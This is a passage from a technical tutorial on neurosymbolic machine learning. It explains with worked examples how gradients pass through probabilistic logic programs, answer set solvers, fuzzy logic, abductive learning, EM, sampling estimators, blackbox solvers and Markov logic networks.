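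A game from the 2018 paper shows what such a derivative means. A player wins if at least one of two coins shows heads or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and red has probability 0.5, so the player wins with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Manhaeve and colleagues obtain derivatives of 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the ball. Each derivative is the probability that the other two events fail, because only then does the remaining event decide the game. A win therefore trains the network mostly on the first coin. The probability of red is a parameter of the program, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights.

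### What one training step does

The usual loss is −log P(answer), which is zero when the program is certain of the right answer and grows as P falls. For the sum of 3 it is −log 0.46 = 0.78. The chain rule splits its derivative with respect to a network weight θ into three factors:

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ), summed over the network's outputs pᵢ.

The circuit provides the first two factors, and ordinary backpropagation provides the third. The program doesn't need access to the network's weights, and training the network requires only one number from the circuit for each output.

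With a softmax output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of value i is pᵢ − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the share of P(answer) that comes from assignments in which the image shows i. For image 1, the value 1 contributes 0.42 of the 0.46, or 91%, the value 2 contributes the other 9%, and the value 0 contributes nothing. The derivative is therefore the same as for an ordinary classifier with the label "91% a 1, 9% a 2". In this way the program converts the pair's label, 3, into a graded label for each image.

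The next table shows one step of size 1 applied directly to the scores. In real training, the step changes the network's weights, which also affects its outputs for all other images.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, before | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Image 1, graded label | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Image 1, after | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Image 2, before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Image 2, graded label | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
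| Image 2, after | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

P(sum = 3) rises from 0.46 to 0.56. Image 1's probability for the value 2 falls even though its derivative, 0.2, is positive, because the softmax probabilities must sum to 1 and the value 1 has the larger derivative.

The graded labels come from the network's current outputs, so training strengthens whichever reading is already most probable. If image 1 actually shows a 2 and image 2 a 1, this step makes the network worse, and other examples have to correct it. A label of 0 means both images show 0, and a label of 4 means both show 2, so these pairs work like fully labelled images.

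Training is less reliable on tasks without such pairs. In one of the 2019 experiments, two networks each had to learn to recognize one of two coins in an image, from labels that gave only whether the coins showed the same side or different sides. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution. With ten additional examples that also gave the side of one coin, only 7 runs failed.

### Proofs that share a fact

In the digit example, we can add the two products because an image can't show both a 1 and a 2, so at most one of the two proofs holds. In the burglar alarm example, both causes could occur together, so we had to correct the sum for the overlap. If two proofs are independent and hold with probabilities x and y, the probability that at least one holds is x + y − xy. This formula fails when the proofs share a fact.

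Suppose a car should brake if a figure is a pedestrian and is on the road, or if it is a pedestrian and is on the crossing. This condition has the form (a and b) or (a and c), where a is "the figure is a pedestrian". If the three facts are independent and each has probability 0.5, each proof has probability 0.25, and the independence formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. The true probability is 0.375, which is the probability of a (0.5) times the probability that at least one of b and c holds (0.75). The formula gives the wrong result because it treats the two proofs as independent, although both depend on a. It uses 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 as the probability that both proofs succeed, but both succeed whenever a, b and c all hold, which has probability 0.125.

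Compilation avoids this error by rewriting the formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, explain that multiplication can replace "and", and addition can replace "or", only in a circuit that is decomposable and deterministic. This means that the parts under an "and" share no facts and the parts under an "or" are never true together. The braking condition has both properties when written as a and (b or (not b and c)). The circuit then gives 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375.

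### Addition, sorting and word problems

DeepProbLog's first experiments compared it with a convolutional network that classified a pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. The 2019 paper gives the accuracy on new pairs for three sizes of training set:

| Training pairs | Trained through the program | Direct classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
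| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The direct classifier must learn 100 digit combinations, while the network inside the program must learn only ten digits. The result with 300 pairs has a standard deviation of 25 points, so individual runs differed widely. Only DeepProbLog had the rule for addition, so the table mostly shows how many labelled examples that rule can replace. The trained digit network also worked for longer numbers without further training.

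The program could also be adapted to handle wrong labels. The researchers replaced a fraction of the sums with random numbers and added an uncertain fact to the program that a label is random, with a probability learned in training. When 80% of the labels were random, this version reached 73% accuracy, compared with 46% for the program without the extra fact and 9% for the direct classifier. It estimated the fraction of random labels at 0.803.

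In the 2018 sorting task, the program contained the whole of bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, except for the decision whether to swap two neighbours. A small network made that decision, and the training data contained only unsorted lists and their sorted versions. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with differentiable Forth, a 2017 system that fills gaps in programs written in the language Forth. They tested both systems on lists of eight and 64 numbers, and both sorted every list correctly after training on lists of two or three. After training on lists of four, differentiable Forth correctly sorted only 49% of the lists of eight and 21% of the lists of 64. DeepProbLog still sorted them all correctly after training on lists of up to six, though the training time it needed grew from 11 seconds for lists of two to 245 seconds for lists of six. The program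 did the sorting and the network only had to learn to compare two numbers, so the perfect scores on long lists are not very surprising. The result still shows that a useful gradient can pass through every swap of a loop.

The word problems each contained three numbers and a question, such as how many books Robert has now. The program relied on networks to read the text and choose the order of the numbers, a first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the third number, and a second operation. This gives 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 possible calculations, and the label was only the final number. DeepProbLog solved between 96% and 97% of new problems, about the same as differentiable Forth's 96%. Language models now solve such problems without such a program, but the experiment mattered at the time because it showed that a network could learn to read text with only a single number as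 the label.

### Answer sets instead of proofs

ProbLog's rules derive conclusions from facts, but some knowledge is easier to write as a restriction, such as the Sudoku rule that no row may contain the same digit twice. Answer set programming, which searches for complete assignments instead of proofs, suits such rules. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) connects neural networks to the answer set solver clingo.

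NeurASP turns each network output into a rule that chooses exactly one of the possible values, and clingo lists the stable models, which are the assignments that the program allows. Two digits have 100 stable models. The probability of a stable model is the product of the network's probabilities for the chosen values, divided by the number of stable models that make the same choices. For example, if one reading of a puzzle has two solutions, each solution gets half of that reading's probability. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the stable models in which it holds.

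In training, each stable model that agrees with the label raises the probabilities of the values it contains and lowers those of their alternatives. In the example with the sum of 3, NeurASP's derivative of log P for image 1 is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.46 = 0.87 for the value 1, −0.87 for the value 2 and −1.74 for the value 0. DeepProbLog's derivatives are 1.30, 0.43 and 0. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all values, so after it NeurASP's gradient has the same direction as DeepProbLog's and is twice as large. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the two systems had almost the same accuracy on digit addition at every iteration. NeurASP trained much faster, because DeepProbLog built a new diagram for each pair of images at each iteration, while listing 100 stable models took little time. Storing the 19 circuits should remove much of that advantage. Yang and colleagues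 note that circuits may work better on other tasks.

The solver can also correct a trained network's output. Yang and colleagues trained a network to read images of Sudoku boards and counted a board as correct only if every cell was right. They then had the solver apply the ban on repeated digits, and later also the requirement that the puzzle has a solution.

| Training boards | Network alone | No repeated digits | Solution must exist |
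|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |

Rules also helped a network learn to solve Sudoku from boards given as numbers. It completed 29.1% of new boards correctly when trained without the rules and 66.5% when trained with them, although it did not use the rules at test time. For shortest paths in a small grid, a network trained on examples alone found the right path in 22.4% of cases. Adding the constraint that the output must be a simple path raised this to 28.9%, and further constraints on reachability and length raised it to 40.1%. Adding a fourth correct constraint, that the path must not use edges missing from the grid, lowered it to 22.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing edges, which change from one example to the next.

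The main argument for NeurASP is its expressive language, which includes counting, optimization, and default rules with exceptions. In one program, a person is smaller than a car by default. If a car is nearer to the camera than a person but fills a smaller box in the image, the program infers that the car is a toy. NeurASP can also train on any logical formula, whereas DeepProbLog requires a single atom as the label. NeurASP is slow because it lists the stable models one by one. Training the Sudoku solver on a million boards would have taken too long, so the researchers used about 63,000.

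### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, instead of counting worlds. A fuzzy truth value of 0.6 for "the cup is red" means that the cup is red to some degree, whereas a probability of 0.6 means that it is either red or not, and that red is somewhat more likely. Neural networks compute the truth values of the atoms, and ordinary functions replace "and", "or" and "not".

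Marra and colleagues list three standard choices of these functions. In product logic, "x and y" is xy and "x or y" is x + y − xy. In Łukasiewicz logic they are max(0, x + y − 1) and min(1, x + y), and in Gödel logic min(x, y) and max(x, y). With every fact at 0.5, the braking condition gives the following values when written in two equivalent ways:

| | (a and b) or (a and c) | a and (b or c) |
|---|---|---|
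| Weighted model count | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product logic | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| Łukasiewicz logic | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gödel logic | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In product and Łukasiewicz logic, the value depends on which version of the rule the programmer writes. Gödel logic gives both versions the same value, but its minimum and maximum each pass the gradient to only one input, so most facts get no gradient from a given example.

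Logic Tensor Networks also handle "for all" and "there exists". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual functions. For truth values u₁ to uₙ, they are

for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

there exists: ((1/n) Σ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where p, which is at least 1, sets the strictness. Suppose a rule is fully true for three objects and has the value 0.2 for a fourth. With p = 1, "for all" is the plain average, 0.8. With p = 2 it is 0.6, and with p = 10 about 0.3. As p grows, the value approaches that of the worst case, as in ordinary logic, where one exception makes "for all" false. A small p spreads the gradient over all objects, and a large p concentrates it on the exceptions.

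The strongest reason to use fuzzy logic on large problems is that the computation needed to evaluate a fuzzy formula grows with its length and the number of objects it covers, while the number of possible worlds doubles with every fact. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes training a Logic Tensor Network as optimization under first-order constraints relaxed into a loss function, and notes that the modeller has many choices in how to relax them.

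These choices can determine whether the network learns anything. Xu and colleagues tried to express "exactly one class is true" with fuzzy operators, so that a network could also learn from unlabelled images. One version equalled 1 for every network output, so it gave no gradient. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not make it useful.

### Rules in the loss or in the network

The remedy that Xu and colleagues proposed, the semantic loss, measures how far a network's outputs are from satisfying a formula. It is the negative logarithm of the formula's weighted model count:

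L = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ),

where the sum covers all assignments that satisfy the formula, the first product covers the variables that are true in the assignment and the second those that are false. Because it counts assignments, equivalent formulas always have the same loss. For a formula with a single variable, it reduces to the ordinary classification loss. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other function has these and a few further natural properties.

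Bortolotti and colleagues give the rule that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.8 to green, 0.7 to clear and 0.4 to forward. The only assignment that breaks the rule is green, clear and not forward, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. The semantic loss is therefore −log 0.664 = 0.41, whatever the right answer for this image is.

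This is also why the loss can use unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. Adding the constraint that each image has exactly one class raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, compared with 98.9% for the best method at the time. The constraint also pushes the network towards confident outputs, which accounts for some of the gain. A loss that only rewarded confidence reached 96.3%.

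For outputs with more structure, the semantic loss helped a great deal but left many outputs invalid. On shortest paths, the share of valid paths rose from 7% to 70%, and the share of correct ones from 6% to 29%. When the network ranked four types of sushi by a person's preference, the share of valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. Accuracy on individual outputs fell slightly in both tasks.

The semantic loss and DeepProbLog's training loss use the same calculation. For the formula "the digits add up to 3", both are −log 0.46. They differ in what happens after training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an alarm that depends on a video and a seismic sensor. With the rule in the loss, three networks predict burglary, earthquake and alarm, and training penalizes disagreement between them. With the rule in the architecture, two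 networks predict burglary and earthquake, and the program computes the alarm from their outputs. The alarm then can't contradict the other two predictions, but an error in the burglary prediction carries over to the alarm.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, a paper from 2022, builds a constraint into a network that predicts all the variables itself. The last layer multiplies the probability of each complete output by 1 if the output satisfies the constraint and by 0 if it doesn't, and then divides by the total that is left:

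p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(y) / Z,

where q is the network's own distribution, c(y) is 1 or 0, and Z is the weighted model count of the constraint. In the traffic example, Z is 0.664. Before the correction, the most probable output is green, clear and not forward. A network trained with the semantic loss can still return it, because the penalty only acts during training. In the layer its probability becomes zero. The most probable output is then green, clear and forward, at 0.224 / 0.664 = 0.34, and the total probability of moving forward rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

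The layer needs the compiled circuit for every prediction, so it only works for constraints that compile to a manageable size. A network trained with the semantic loss predicts as fast as one trained without it. Marra and colleagues add that a programmer can change a rule in the architecture without retraining the network, while a rule in the loss is spread across the weights, where nobody can edit it.

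Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a wrong formula in the loss only biases training, and enough labelled data can still outweigh it. A semantic probabilistic layer, however, gives probability zero to any output the formula wrongly excludes, even when the image clearly shows it. A layer is therefore better for rules that hold by definition, such as those of Sudoku. For rules that hold most of the time, a loss is better, and a programmer can also attach a weight to each rule, as in Markov logic.

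## Training a network when the reasoner gives no gradient

Prolog, a route planner, a Python script or a call to a language model returns only an answer, with no gradient, unlike a compiled circuit. A network can still learn from such a reasoner because training needs a signal only at the network's outputs. In the example with the sum 3, that signal came from a graded label for each image. Any procedure that produces reasonable graded labels can replace differentiation through the reasoner, and ordinary backpropagation then trains the network. Marra and colleagues therefore count the belief that the symbolic component must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPNL* that even with a black-box program, the probability of an answer is differentiable in the network's outputs because it is still a sum of products of those outputs.

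### Abductive learning

Abduction means reasoning backwards from a result to something that would explain it. In abductive learning, the reasoner looks for concept values that would explain the label, and the network trains on these values as if a person had supplied them. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the procedure, which has these steps:

1. The network picks the most probable value for each concept.
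2. The reasoner checks whether these values and the rules give the known answer. If they do, the network trains on them.
3. If they don't, the reasoner finds all combinations of values that would give the answer.
4. It selects the combination that agrees best with the network's probabilities.
5. The network trains on the selected values, which researchers call pseudo-labels.

In the running example, the network reads the images as 1 and 2. Their sum is 3, as the label requires, so this reading becomes the pseudo-label. If the label were 2, the reading would be wrong, and the reasoner would find three candidates: (0, 2) with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, (1, 1) with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and (2, 0) with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It would select (1, 1), the most probable, and the second image would get the label 1 instead of 2.

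Prolog suits this search because it can run a rule backwards. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) describes an early system that had to read images of equations without knowing the arithmetic behind them. It used Prolog variables as blanks. For example, an undertrained network might read an equation as five 1s, which isn't a valid equation under any arithmetic. The system would then blank out the second and fourth symbols, and Prolog could fill them with a plus sign and an equals sign and suppose a rule by which 1 and 1 give 1.

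An explanation that fits the label may still be false, because only one combination of concept values is correct for each input. Every other candidate is a potential false label. For example, 670 sequences of four digits sum to 18, and an untrained network gives the reasoner almost no basis for choosing among them. The general procedure in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which applies abductive learning to biology, therefore starts from a network already trained on labelled data. The search can also be slow, since checking whether a set of first-order formulas is consistent with given facts is NP-hard.

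Abductive learning is therefore a good choice when the rules already exist as a logic program, few combinations explain each label, and the network starts out fairly accurate. Its main weakness is that selecting one explanation discards the network's uncertainty. In the running example, hard selection trains on (1, 2) as if it were certain, even if (1, 2) is only slightly more probable than (2, 1), as it might be early in training.

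### Expectation maximization

Expectation maximization (EM) keeps all the explanations and weights them. Statisticians have used it since 1977 to fit models with hidden variables, and in a neurosymbolic system the concepts are the hidden variables. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, turn it into a general training method with two alternating steps:

1. In the expectation step, an inference engine takes the network's probabilities and calculates the posterior, which is the probability of each combination of concept values given the label. For the sum 3, this is 0.913 for (1, 2) and 0.087 for (2, 1).
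2. In the maximization step, the network trains on the posterior as a soft label. The posterior counts as a constant, so the gradient passes only through the network.

If the posterior is exact, this gives the same gradient as differentiating log P through the program. Let p(z) be the network's probability for a combination z, and let P be the sum of p(z) over all combinations that give the label. By the chain rule,

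∇ log P = (1/P) Σ ∇p(z).

The same rule gives ∇p(z) = p(z) ∇ log p(z), and substituting this yields

∇ log P = Σ (p(z)/P) ∇ log p(z).

The factor p(z)/P is the posterior, so the right-hand side is the gradient for training on soft labels. In the example, the derivative of log P with respect to image 1's probability for the value 1 is 0.6 / 0.46 = 1.30 when we differentiate through the program, and 0.913 / 0.7 = 1.30 when we use soft labels.

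The two gradients are equal only at the network outputs the engine used to calculate the posterior. A variant of EM takes several training steps on the same posterior, which requires less inference but makes the later steps approximate. EM has little advantage when the program compiles to a small circuit, because a backward pass through the circuit already gives the posterior with little computation. It is more useful when compilation fails or when the best inference engine for the problem is hard to differentiate.

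Seibt and colleagues tested this on the addition of two numbers of up to 100 handwritten digits each, with only the total as the label. Their engine used belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages about their probable values. It is exact here because the digits, carries and sum form a graph without loops. The table gives the accuracy on new sums and the training time:

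| | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the inference | 92.2%, 2.2 min | 72.8%, 7.9 min | 11.6%, 36.3 min |
| EM with exact posterior | 92.5%, 1.3 min | 74.9%, 2.0 min | 9.2%, 8.5 min |
| EM with the best explanation only | 33.4%, 1.3 min | 30.4%, 2.4 min | 0%, 13.1 min |

At 100 digits, EM also cut peak memory from 91 to 36 gigabytes. DeepStochLog, an exact method that relies on knowledge compilation, timed out at 15 digits.

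The 9.2% accuracy on sums of two 100-digit numbers corresponds to reading about 98.8% of images correctly, because a sum is normally correct only if the network reads all 200 images correctly. The 15-digit result corresponds to about 99% per image. The method therefore still learned to read digits, at least on average, though its accuracy at 100 digits had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across five runs.

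Hard selection, shown in the last row of the table, trained unreliably. Its standard deviations were 33 points at 4 digits and 40 at 15, so some runs learned the digits and others didn't. Seibt and colleagues suggest that keeping only the best explanation introduces a bias that traps training in poor solutions.

Researchers tested other approximations on a Sudoku task, in which the network learned from images of valid grids and then had to tell valid grids from invalid ones. Belief propagation reached 89.7% accuracy on 4×4 grids but failed on 9×9 grids, whose constraints form many loops. Drawing whole grids at random hardly ever produces a valid one, so the researchers also tried a sampler that weights each digit by the share of its row, column and box constraints that it satisfies. This sampler reached 86.3% on the small grids in 1.4 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for belief propagation.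 On 9×9 grids it reached 53.3%, barely better than guessing, since half of the test grids were valid. The best method in the comparison reached only 59.2%.

An exact posterior can also reinforce a mistake, as the graded labels for the digits could. Suppose two coin images both show heads, the label is "same side", and the network gives each image a probability of 0.8 for tails. The probability is then 0.64 for two tails and 0.04 for two heads, so the soft label for each image is 94% tails, and training on it makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

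*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) analyses when such errors become permanent. It studies a simplified model with yes/no concepts and fixed image features, trained on soft labels from the exact posterior. If any two explanations of the training labels differ in at least two concepts, the network's current reading becomes final once the explanations' total probability exceeds one half. Later changes to the optimizer can't change that reading as long as the steps stay small. In the coin example the total is 0.68, so the network would settle on two tails. If two explanations differ in only one concept, there is no signal to settle that concept. For example, if an alarm sounds and the network is certain of a burglary, the label gives no information about whether there was also an earthquake.

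Gao and Jiang also prove that training can end with wrong concepts that violate some of the rules, even when only the true explanation fits all the labels. In their image experiments, training with the optimizers SGD and Adam led to different explanations of the same data. These results also matter for training through a differentiable program, since the gradient is the same.

### Sampling and running the program

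Some programs can only run forwards. Nobody can query a Python script or a paid language model for all the inputs that would produce a given answer, but a developer can try some inputs and see which ones work. REINFORCE, an estimator from 1992, does this as follows:

1. Draw a value for each concept from the network's probabilities.
2. Run the program on these values.
3. Give the draw a reward of 1 if the answer matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't.
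4. Multiply the reward by ∇ log p(z), average over several draws, and move the weights in that direction.

On average, this gives exactly the gradient of P. But individual estimates vary widely, and draws with a wrong answer contribute nothing. In the running example, 46% of draws have the sum 3. An untrained network that guesses two four-digit numbers gets their total right at most once in 10,000 draws, and with 15 digits at most once in 10¹⁵. The expected gradient also shrinks as P does. Seibt and colleagues show that if EM estimates its posterior by keeping only the successful draws, it is nearly the same as REINFORCE, except that EM divides by P, which removes this shrinkage. Neither method learns anything if no draw succeeds.

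*Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2023) introduces IndeCateR, an estimator that reduces the variance by trying every value of one concept at a time and sampling only the other concepts. For image 1 in the running example, it draws a digit for image 2 and runs the program with image 1 set to 0, 1 and 2. If the draw is a 2, which happens 60% of the time, only the value 1 gives the sum 3. If the draw is a 1 (20%), only the value 2 does, and if it is a 0, none does. On average, the values 0, 1 and 2 receive 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which are the exact derivatives from the circuit.

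IndeCateR runs the program D × K × N times for D concepts with K values each and N draws. For 16 digits and ten draws, that is 1,600 runs per example. In a synthetic test, its estimates from a single draw had variance orders of magnitude lower than other estimators had with 1,000 draws. The method assumes that the concepts are independent given the input.

*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also uses the runs that give a wrong answer. Its method, ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend), treats the sampled inputs and outputs as a small logic program. Suppose the draws are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with the sums 3, 1 and 3. ISED scores the answer 3 at 0.46, the value the circuit gives, and the answer 1 at 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It then rescales the scores and trains the network to raise the score of 3 and lower the score of 1, whereas REINFORCE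 would ignore the draw (1, 0).

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared the methods on sums of single handwritten digits. IndeCateR+ is a variant of IndeCateR adapted to long sums.

| | 8 digits, 80 samples | 8 digits, 800 samples | 16 digits, 1,600 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| IndeCateR | 5.4% | 89.6% | 5.2% |
| IndeCateR+ | 10.2% | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| ISED | 87.3% | 87.7% | 8.1% |

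ISED is the better choice when each run of the reasoner takes a lot of compute, while IndeCateR+ is better when runs take little compute and there are many concepts. De Smet and colleagues found that success at 16 digits depended on drawing fresh samples for each image.

ISED is mainly useful for programs that have no logical form. In one task, a network classified the objects in a photograph, and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, named the type of room from the list of objects. ISED reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for IndeCateR and 12.2% for REINFORCE. However, taking 100 samples for each of the 830 training photographs can require 83,000 calls to GPT-4o in one pass through the data. Sampling is unnecessary if the program has few possible inputs. In another task, GPT-4 named a plant from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf, which allow only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations, so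 a developer could store all 120 answers and calculate the exact gradient.

### Gradients from extra solver calls

Route planners and schedulers search for the cheapest solution, given a cost for each part. Such a solver does have a gradient with respect to the costs, but it is zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in the cost of one road usually leaves the best route unchanged. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, replace this useless gradient with one from a second solver call:

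1. The network outputs the costs w, and the solver returns the best solution y, with a 1 for each part it uses and a 0 for each part it doesn't.
2. The loss compares y with the correct solution and gives the derivative dL/dy.
3. The solver runs again on the costs w + λ dL/dy, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This makes wrong parts more expensive and missing parts cheaper, and the result is a second solution, y′.
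4. The network receives (y′ − y) / λ as the gradient for its costs.

Suppose a network estimates a cost of 3 for a hill route and 4 for a valley route, and the valley is correct. The solver chooses the hill, so y = (1, 0). If the loss counts wrong entries, dL/dy is (1, −1). With λ = 2, the new costs are 5 and 2, the solver chooses the valley, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). A training step of size 1 changes the costs to 3.5 each. With λ = 0.2, the new costs would be 3.2 and 3.8, the solver would still choose the hill, and the gradient would be zero. A larger λ gives a useful gradient more often, but that gradient follows the original loss less closely.

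Vlastelica and colleagues trained networks on terrain maps from the game Warcraft II, with only the shortest path as the label. On new 30×30 maps, the network with a path solver found an optimal path 94% of the time. A standard image network that predicted the path directly reached 96% on its training maps and 0% on new ones. Another network learned to place countries' capitals on a globe from pictures of their flags, with the shortest round trip as the label. It recovered the locations only up to a rotation of the globe, because the solver receives only distances.

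*Implicit MLE* (Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi, 2021) introduced implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), which adds random noise to the network's scores before calling the solver, so the solver sometimes returns solutions that are only nearly the best. I-MLE then shifts the scores in the direction that should reduce the loss, calls the solver again with the same noise, and uses the difference between the two solutions as the gradient. Without noise, this gradient has the same direction as Vlastelica and colleagues' gradient in the example with the two routes. I-MLE needs only a solver for the most probable solution, but its gradient is biased. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) explains that part of the bias arises because, for complex problems, solving with noisy scores doesn't sample exactly from the intended distribution.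 *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes an adaptive version that adjusts λ during training until a chosen share of the gradient's entries are nonzero.

Both methods suit problems that already have a fast solver and an objective that is a sum over the parts of a solution. They are a poor fit for Sudoku grids of handwritten digits. Seibt and colleagues left I-MLE out of their Sudoku comparison because finding the most probable valid grid at every training step would have taken too much computation.

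One experiment on the Warcraft maps compared I-MLE with EM and a partial-credit sampler that runs a path solver on each sampled map. EM did better on 12×12 maps, reaching 98.8% accuracy after 7 minutes of training, while I-MLE reached 95.3% after 27 minutes. On 30×30 maps, I-MLE reached 93.4% with little variation between runs but took 228 minutes. EM took 8 minutes and averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs did very well and others failed. A developer could do about 27 EM runs in the time of one I-MLE run and keep the one that does best on held-out maps.

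## Combining neural predictions with weighted relational rules

Many useful regularities have exceptions. For example, scientific papers usually cite papers on the same topic. Statistical relational learning can give such a regularity a weight instead of enforcing it strictly. One rule can then connect a network's predictions for thousands of objects, so a confident prediction about one paper can change an uncertain prediction about another.

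### Two linked documents

Suppose a classifier reads documents A and B separately and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being about biology. A cites B, and a rule with weight 1.5 favors linked documents sharing a topic. A rule with weight w multiplies the score of every case that satisfies it by e^w, which is about 4.48 here.

| Documents about biology | Classifier alone | Factor from the rule | Product | Share of total |
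|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 4.48 | 1.613 | 65.5% |
| only A | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1 | 0.540 | 21.9% |
| only B | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 | 1.6% |
| neither | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 4.48 | 0.269 | 10.9% |

Adding the rows in which B is about biology gives a probability of 0.67, up from 0.4. For A, the sum is 0.87, down from 0.9 because B's lower probability reduces it. With a weight of 0, both documents would keep their original probabilities. With an unlimited weight, only the first and last rows would matter, and both documents would end at 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86.

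The table is a small Markov logic network. In general, such a network gives each possible world ω the probability

P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(ω)), summed over all rules i,

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(ω) is the number of its groundings that hold in ω. The normalizing constant Z adds up the exponentials for all worlds, so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the table, the total of the products, 2.462, does this job.

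The classifier adds one weighted rule per document to the formula. The weight for "A is about biology" is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and the weight for B is log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. A network with a yes/no output already computes these weights as the scores it passes to the function σ. Using them gives the same shares as in the table.

All groundings of a rule have the same weight, so a few numbers can describe a network of any size. Marra and colleagues illustrate this with two people, John and Mary, and two rules. One rule, with weight 2.0, is that people smoke if someone who influences them smokes. The other, with weight 0.5, is that stressed people smoke. Together the rules have six groundings but only two weights.

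### When weighted rules are worth their cost

A ProbLog rule can state that a document is about biology, with some probability, if a linked document is. For two linked documents A and B, ProbLog can evaluate this rule even though it makes each document's topic depend on the other's. But a positive rule only adds proofs, so it would raise the probability that each document is about biology and could never lower A's because B is unlikely to be. Markov logic needs no direction for the link, and evidence about either document can raise or lower the other's probability.

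Weighted rules are a better choice than probabilistic logic programs when objects influence one another in cycles, when regularities have exceptions, or when many linked objects must be labeled together (collective classification). They also avoid assuming that a network's predictions are independent, an assumption that can contribute to the network learning the wrong meanings for concepts. Probabilistic logic programs are simpler when the rules hold by definition, and their probabilities are easier to interpret than weights.

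The weight of 0.5 on the stress rule shows why. Suppose nothing else is known about a person. Three of the four worlds satisfy the rule, including both worlds in which the person isn't stressed. Each of the three gets the factor e^0.5 = 1.65, and the fourth gets 1. The probability of stress is then (1.65 + 1) / (3 × 1.65 + 1) = 0.45. Without the rule it would be 0.5, so the rule makes stress less likely even though it describes what stress causes. In ProbLog, adding a rule for smoking leaves the probability of stress unchanged.

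The effect of a weight also depends on the number of links. If B has one neighbour that is certainly about biology, the weight of 1.5 raises B's probability from 0.4 to 0.75. With three such neighbours, it rises to 0.98. A weight that works well in a sparse network can therefore outweigh the classifier's prediction in a dense one.

The other difficulty is computing Z. The citation network Citeseer contains 3,327 papers on six topics, so the sum would have 6^3,327 terms, a number with 2,589 digits. Practical systems can avoid this sum by looking only for the most probable world, since Z is the same for every world and doesn't affect which one is most probable. Allowing truth values between true and false makes this search easier. Systems can also avoid the sum during training by using a local substitute for the full probability.

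### Probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) gives every atom a truth value between 0 and 1 and uses the Łukasiewicz operators. The rule "if a then b" has the truth value min(1, 1 − a + b), which falls short of 1 by max(0, a − b), so the shortfall is zero when b is at least as true as a. PSL multiplies each shortfall, or its square, by the rule's weight and sums the results over all groundings to get the energy. Inference looks for the truth values with the lowest energy.

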